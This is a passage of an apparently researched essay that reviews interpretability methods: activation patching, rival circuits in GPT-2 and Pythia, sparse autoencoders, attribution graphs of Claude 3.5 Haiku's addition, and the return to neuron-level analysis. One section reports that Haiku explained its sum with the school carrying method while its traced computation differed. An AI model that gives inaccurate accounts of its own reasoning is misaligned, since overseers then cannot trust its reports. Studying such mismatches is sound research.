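But these neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The activations were typically about 2.5 in size and differed from their averages by only 0.12. The rest of the network evidently relied on this steady input, much as a neuron relies on its bias. Setting the activations to zero removed this input, whereas Yavuz preserved it by using values from another question. There is no sign that the neurons carried information specific to Paris.

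The choice between zeroing and resampling depends on what is being tested. Zeroing tests whether the network depends on a component's output at all, while resampling tests whether it depends on what differs between the chosen prompts. For example, the neurons might carry information that all ten questions share, such as "this is a multiple-choice question", and swapping values among those questions could not reveal it.

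### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" A model can first find the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer the bridge. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B knew nearly all the separate facts in 20 such questions but answered only 11 or 12 of the full questions correctly. Yavuz kept 10 or 11 questions for each model.

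For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a run where the model answered only the first step. The model then scored the answer to that step, called the bridge, above the right answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. One answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba", and the answer to a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower changed from "Paris" to "France". Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. The patch raised the bridge's score and lowered the right answer's by similar amounts, so it did more than damage the original answer.

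However, some of the effect was damage from the patching itself. When Yavuz patched in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin typically fell by about half as much, though the estimates varied widely. We therefore can't conclude that the neurons store only the bridge.

A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. In the Lion King example, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. On other questions, a single neuron was sometimes enough. Often two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

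| Model | Questions on which separate subsets each worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

These counts include only the questions on which the whole group changed the preferred answer.

Two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each change the answer may not be separate mechanisms. Suppose intervening on any one of the 12 neurons lowers the answer margin by one point, and these effects add up. If the margin starts at 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, so the group can be divided into four non-overlapping sets that each do so. If it starts at 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the starting margin differs.

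The real neurons behaved somewhat like this. Their effects were roughly additive, though the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Separate subsets worked on 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but on only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

The groups also had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the same question, but little effect on other questions, even with activations from the matching first step. This makes them better candidates for carrying question-specific information than the neurons in the capital-city experiment. But Yavuz patched only the last token of each prompt, so important computation may have happened at earlier tokens.

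### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Méloux and colleagues had found many rival explanations in tiny networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rivals to whole circuits in language models. They used gradient descent to search for a small set of connections that can do the task with everything else set to zero, and without which the rest of the model cannot do it. After finding one such circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

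Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 small that identify indirect objects, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both were right on every test prompt, yet they shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 32,491 connections, would share about 46. Chen and colleagues also found pairs of circuits with little overlap on eight other tasks. Across 20 searches for indirect-object circuits, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

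The circuits are less separate than they look from these numbers. A and B shared 64% of the heads and layers that appeared in either, so they mostly connected the same components differently. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active side by side in the normal model, but one of their measurements counts against this. When they removed all of A's connections, 1,193 of B's remained, yet the model was right only 46% of the time. If B worked independently in the normal model, it should have kept the accuracy high. Either B needs the 96 shared connections, or it works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

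Chen and colleagues also looked for connections common to many of their circuits, and in this way found a circuit of only three connections that was right 86.7% of the time on its own. The input goes to the first layer of neurons, then to the values of one attention head, and from there to the output. No connection supplies the head's queries or keys, so it should attend to all words equally. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover. A plausible explanation is that the head lowers the score of every word it reads, so "Ben", which appears twice, loses more than "Anna". This method would differ from the one Wang and colleagues describe, in which heads select a particular name.

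When Chen and colleagues removed these three connections from circuits they had already found, the circuits were right only about half the time. When they barred the search from using the connections, it found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. They got accurate circuits without these connections only by splitting the task into prompts where the answer is the first name and prompts where it is the second. But this changes the task, because a circuit given only the first kind of prompt could copy the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. The accurate circuits on the split tasks are therefore weak evidence that the original task has no essential parts.

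### Why there may be many circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that different circuits can have the same effect. They assume that each part of the model contributes a roughly fixed amount to the answer scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its parts' contributions. There are more possible circuits than totals we can tell apart, so by the pigeonhole principle some circuits must share a total. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 parts out of 20. If we can distinguish only 1,000 totals, at least 185 of these choices must have the same total.

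If enough circuits have the same total, some pair must also have little overlap, because only a limited number of circuits overlap heavily with any given one. If both circuits' scores are close enough to the full model's, the highest-scoring answer stays the same, so both circuits give the model's answers.

The counting step proves that two circuits have similar effects, but it doesn't prove that either does the task, so Chen and colleagues have to assume that the circuits' scores stay close to the full model's. The counting also has to cover every test prompt at once. Their proof divides GPT-2 small into 156 parts, giving 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Even if we distinguish only two levels of score on each prompt, 156 prompts have 2¹⁵⁶ possible results, so two circuits no longer have to share a result. Dividing the model into individual connections would allow many more circuits, but the assumption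 that the connections' effects add up would still need support.

A stricter test can reduce the number of competing circuits. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits for identifying indirect objects shared 6% of their connections when the search considered only the task. When the circuits also had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for all possible next words, the least similar pair shared 34%. The stricter test is better for researchers who want to know how the model computes its answer, not just one way its parts can produce it.

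### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a search can return different circuits even when the model seems to do the same thing. In their main task, the model saw a list of sixteen random words, then the first five again, and had to supply the sixth. They made separate prompts from words in four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They then used ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' pruning method, to find circuits for each condition. With three repetitions per condition in each of five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they obtained 75 circuits.

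The search mostly chose by chance the connections that seemed specific to one frequency band, since only 1% of the connections that appeared in a single band turned up in all three repetitions. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference.

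Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where they had found the added connections. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the full circuits' accuracy.

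In another test, the researchers used the full models instead of the circuits and patched activations from the end of a prompt with words from one band into a prompt with words from another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the target of the first prompt at least 94% of the time. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. Together, these results are good evidence that the models use largely the same mechanism to copy rare and common words. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results but did not include the patching test.

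To make sure that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used attention for copying and layers of neurons for recall. In these six networks, the connections specific to one task did not help with the other at all.

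In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater number of connections in the circuits from rarer words. They also warn that many earlier studies kept every outgoing connection from each selected component, including those the search had rejected. Doing the same raised the apparent accuracy of their own shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

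### When researchers make different choices

The EU's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk AI systems reach their outputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would document the same circuit. Mahale searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Each setting came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

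A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. When two circuits were the same size, their statements still listed different layers 27% of the time. Random sets of connections disagreed 38% of the time, so the circuits were more consistent than random sets, but not reliable enough for an audit.

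Bayat Makou and colleagues had found circuits that were different versions of one mechanism. Mahale tested whether the same was true of these circuits by comparing which prompts each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, only slightly more than we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance, was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

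### Why the two studies disagree

The studies appear to contradict each other, but they compared very different collections of circuits.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying from a list | Indirect objects |
| What varied | How common the words were | Seven choices made by the analyst |
| Average accuracy of the circuits | 88% to 96%, except in the smallest model | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
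| Agreement on which prompts were right | 78% to 93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |

Many of Mahale's circuits could hardly do the task. A third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is chance for a choice between two names. There is no reason to expect two circuits that perform near chance to make the same mistakes. Disagreement between such circuits shows that the analyst's choices can produce bad circuits, but it is little evidence about whether the good ones share a mechanism.

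Poor circuits don't fully explain the low kappa, which was below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where circuits were usually right. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not correct for chance, and their circuits may not have agreed much more than chance would predict either. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of prompts. By the same rough calculation, circuits with the average accuracies in the table would agree 79% to 92% of the time, almost exactly the range that Bayat Makou and colleagues observed. Their case for a shared mechanism therefore depends on the transfer and patching tests, which Mahale did not repeat.

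Two circuits that make unrelated mistakes may still perform the same computation, because each search cuts different connections and the replacement signals may disturb that computation on different prompts. To settle the dispute, researchers could take only the accurate circuits from Mahale's collection, find the connections specific to each, and test whether those connections can replace one another. The studies so far support the conclusions that one careful method can return many versions of what looks like a single mechanism, and that changing the method can lead to circuits that describe the model differently or don't work.

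### Better controls

Besides random components, Yavuz recommends a content-matched control, which uses activations from prompts of the same form but with different content. The capital-city neurons had passed the comparison with random neurons but failed this control. For a claim about a particular fact, the replacement should change that fact and as little else as possible.

Testing every subset of a group of neurons can show how much of the group is necessary, but this is only practical for small groups because each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets. Goodfire's 18 neurons have 262,144 subsets, and a group of 40 would have about a trillion. The result also applies only to the neurons in the group, because others outside it might work just as well. Researchers should report the answer margin, since a small margin makes it easy for many subsets to succeed.

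For larger circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on the others' inputs. Mahale suggests that anyone who presents a circuit as evidence should also report what share of the defensible settings supports the same claim.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about changes to the example prompts. The method deletes each example with a fixed probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and excludes it if the search rejects it in more than that share. It makes no decision about the remaining connections, but also leaves them out of the circuit.

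Suppose that p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, and we replace one example. In 60% of the runs, the method deletes that example anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can affect only the other 40%, and can therefore lower a connection's share from 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. For r changes, the method deletes all the affected examples with probability pʳ, so the majority is safe as long as

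τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5.

With these settings, the guarantee covers one addition, deletion or replacement. A higher p covers more changes but leaves fewer examples for each search. Because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues applied this certification to edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small. On the task of identifying indirect objects, the ordinary and certified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified one used 13% of the model's connections rather than 30%. On a different set of prompts for the same task, the figures were 49% and 80%. The ordinary search evidently included many unnecessary connections, though Anani and colleagues chose the best certification settings for each task.

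The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the search method or the kind of ablation, so two methods could produce different certified circuits. A method that always makes the same mistake would also pass certification. Researchers therefore still have to test separately whether the circuit does the task and whether it does it the same way the model does.

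## Evidence from learned replacement components and from single neurons

The circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia consisted of attention heads, neurons and connections, which are parts the designers chose. A learned algorithm may not divide into the same parts, so from 2023 onwards many researchers trained a second model to find units that fit the algorithm better. In autumn 2026, others argued that single neurons had already been good enough.

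### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, recalls two studies from 2023. In a small language model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

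The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer must represent three features with only two numbers per input. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later neuron uses that feature's coordinates as its weights. If only the first feature is present, the three weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. The first number changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither number represents a single feature.

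Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may instead be using concepts unfamiliar to the researcher. For example, a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system could look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who has not studied thermodynamics.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

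If superposition is right, we need to recover the overlapping directions before we can study how they interact. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector x as a combination of a few items from a long list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The list has m items, usually many more than there are numbers in x. Each fᵢ is the activation of one learned feature, and column i of V is that feature's direction. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂. The second penalises feature activity, so that most features are 0 on any given input. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

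This penalty can affect which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose the columns of V have length 1, and a network represents "red" and "triangle" along two perpendicular directions, each with activation 1. If the autoencoder has a separate feature for each, the penalty on a red triangle is 2λ. A single "red triangle" feature along the diagonal gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours adding the combined feature when the autoencoder has spare capacity, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

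Autoencoder features also make circuits hard to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that each feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, again using only a few active features. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder and follow the connections between features.

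### From a replacement model to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The training loss also has two parts, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their activations. The largest transcoder, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

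When they replaced all the neurons of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same about half the time. The test was fairly demanding because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But a replacement that changes half of these predictions is a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for every prompt:

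- They run the original model and record how far each layer's true output is from the transcoder's prediction. They add these differences back as error terms.
- They fix the attention heads' weights on earlier tokens at the values from the original run. They do the same for the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations.
- They calculate the effect of each active feature on each later one. If feature s has activation aₛ and a combined weight w to feature t, its contribution is aₛ × w. The contributions to t add up exactly to its input.
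- They remove the features and connections that matter least to the output, and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph. By default, the removal step cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a one-fifth drop in the share of behaviour explained. A graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The graph reproduces the original model's output exactly because of the corrections, so the match is not evidence that the graph has the right mechanism. If a layer's true output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, an error term of 0.8 is added. The graph doesn't explain where the 0.8 came from, and the error would be different on another prompt. The graph also holds attention fixed, so it can show what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word.

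Researchers therefore test a graph by changing features in the original model. Some agreement is again automatic, because the usual intervention holds a range of layers at chosen values, which forces the results within that range to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and treat changes in the model's final output as the most important check. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

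### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known graph is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. Two paths run side by side:

| Path | Intermediate features | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | "Add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | "Ends in 6" and "ends in 9", then "6 plus 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

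The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why an intermediate step of this kind is necessary. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these two pairs contain the same four numbers and so provide the same total input. A single feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The same limit applies to the model's neurons and to the transcoder's features. A lookup table is not the only way to overcome this limit, since networks trained on modular addition use waves instead.

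The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened and the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

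Better evidence that "6 plus 9" is a real part of the model comes from texts that are not sums. The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements where a period of 38 to 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. An accident of the transcoder's training would be unlikely to change the year by the right amount.

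The graphs also show Haiku using two procedures to answer one question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". But the graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so finding the two-step route did not rule out a second one.

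### The explanation Claude gave

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains no such sequence of steps. The researchers had checked that the same features were active when the sum was part of this longer conversation.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between the model's explanation of addition and its actual computation to training. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add through weight changes that improved its predictions. Training did not require the explanation to describe the computation. A correct answer with a sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence about the learned algorithm, even when the explanation is a valid way to solve the problem.

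A single question to one model from 2024 does not show that models can never report their own computations. The graph traces how Haiku produced "95" but not how it produced the sentence about carrying, so we don't know whether any information about the actual calculation influenced that sentence.

The case against carrying is also less direct than it looks, because the answer 98 fits both accounts. The school method gives 98 for 39 + 59 too. The change from 1995 to 1998 also fits both, since 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 each require a carry. A sharper test would substitute "2 plus 1" for "6 plus 9". With nothing to carry, the school method would give 83, while the two-path account predicts 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3. The stronger evidence for two paths is that the rough-size features hardly changed when the researchers suppressed the last digit. But a carry could still be hidden in the error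 terms or in the choice of where to attend. The graph also does not show how Haiku recognises that a table or a citation calls for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a challenge for future work.

### Parts of the network or products of the tool

Four lines of work from 2025 tested whether autoencoder features are properties of the network. In the first, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, from 70 million to nearly 7 billion parameters in size. They had a language model describe each feature and measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. Features from random and trained models scored about equally well. This can happen because a random transformer still gives similar activations to each occurrence of a word, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for that word. A description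 that predicts a feature's activity well is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their features. Features varied less between runs for autoencoders with a penalty like the one above than for a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model uses.

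Patrick Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes. Larger ones often split a feature into more specific versions, and also found features that smaller ones had missed. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". As in the red triangle example, the sparsity penalty rewards a combined feature if there is room for one. No size of autoencoder clearly had the right level of detail.

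In the fourth test, a practical one, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes restricted to autoencoder features. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team then made autoencoders a lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, simple methods also beat autoencoders at steering a model towards a concept. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply to AxBench which argues that autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines.

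An older complaint is that autoencoders leave too much out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires inserting several. In the replies, Neel Nanda agreed that the loss was real but doubted that anyone could accurately convert it into computing power, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

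The defenders' best argument is that these tests measure different things. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, while an autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. The probe's better detection of harmful intent does not count against this use. The random-network result also does not count against features that pass an intervention test, such as "6 plus 9". But the seed and size results limit what can be concluded from such a feature, because it can influence the output and still belong to one of many equally good ways to divide the same activations.

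*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared learned features with the neurons themselves, a control that earlier work had mostly lacked. It found that neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features. If this is right, sparsity is not a reason to train an autoencoder.

A further difficulty would remain even with perfect features. A transformer's layers all communicate through each token's residual stream, a vector with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two unrelated features can have a large weight between them. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, many made no sense. The list became more sensible when they weighted each connection by how often the two features were active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in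 a tiny language model*, study these accidental connections and define them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. However, whether a connection is irrelevant depends on the texts the model is given. Two features that never occur together in millions of ordinary tokens might do so in an unusual prompt, and the connection would then have an effect.

### The return to neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay reexamines the evidence that had made superposition persuasive. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, to be recovered later. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word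 post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), it responded to a V shape that both share.

Cammarata attributes the remaining confusion to the network's design. InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When the architecture was updated with later improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, the neurons became coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that each neuron in a smaller network will represent more unrelated things.

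For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says that the figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one function that grew by association, but such links are easy to find in hindsight, and someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two functions.

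A prediction is a better test than a plausible story, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide several. They used research agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested the descriptions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge from the description whether the neuron will fire in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description | Repairs 73% of the damage from ablation that could be repaired |
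| Write a text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens |

The simulation is the most informative of these because it covers both how active the neuron is at each token and whether the difference affects the model. A judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. If it misjudges 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, and the neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, only about 16% of the passages it picks out would contain a real activation.

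Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some are polysemantic. Their descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest activations, which they found account for most of its influence.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.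 They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent related concepts.

Findings about single neurons also depend on the tool used to study them. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output with the Jacobian lens, which averages many measurements of how small changes in the activations affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy measurements can corrupt this average, and offer an improved version of the lens. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the original lens did worse than an older and simpler method at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is a reason to check the findings on Llama with another lens, though it doesn't refute them.

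Neurons also fall short when judged by DeepMind's practical test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### How many neurons, and on which texts

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have a clear function. ARC could describe several neurons in its 432-parameter network and still not explain how accurate the network was.

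Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, while one shared group is always active. They did not ablate the shared group. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the same rule keeps about 18% of all active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once the shared group is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

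inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a greater number:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

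A cross-layer transcoder has only about a hundred active features per token, but this sparsity comes with much larger errors. A list of one-line descriptions for each of 286,000 neurons would be closer to a complete record of the calculation than to an algorithm. Far fewer neurons may matter for a single narrow behaviour, as in Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration.

inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron that sees only tokens of a certain kind will look specialised whatever it computes. Whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied is not yet known.

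testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair request, since a description that holds on ordinary text says little about the unexpected behaviour that researchers most want to anticipate. The same applies to transcoder features.

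Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and be rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while Turner and colleagues are right about the accidental connections between them. However, Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic. The dispute is unresolved both within Anthropic and outside it.

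### One sum, several algorithms

The choice of units affects which algorithm researchers report for addition. With transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues found two paths and a lookup table. They describe similar work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons and reported a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that together favour the right answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for geometric structure in three mid-sized models, found numbers arranged along a helix, and proposed that the models add with the Clock algorithm. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* also reports circles in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. A search for a carry variable in the same model found directions that passed the swap test, but Llama did not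 depend on them.

Some of these accounts may describe the same computation. Suppose one turn of the helix covers ten numbers, so each step is 36 degrees. The digit 6 is then at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. A feature for "ends in 5" and a point at 180 degrees therefore carry the same information. A second rotation that repeats every hundred numbers would give the sum's rough size.

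The two accounts still predict different results for some interventions. If the model adds angles, turning the representation of 6 by 36 degrees should raise the last digit of the answer by one, whatever the other number is. If it uses a table, removing the entry for 6 plus 9 should disrupt the answer to 36 + 59 but not the answer to 36 + 58. The published studies used different models and different sums, so some of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the units. Applying both interventions to one model, over all pairs of two-digit numbers, would help separate these two sources of disagreement.

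## Evidence from hardware and numerical precision

The competing accounts of how language models do addition all treat activations as exact numbers, but chips round nearly every number they calculate. We can usually ignore the rounding, but we need to include facts about the chip when a description of the algorithm gives wrong predictions without them.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32.

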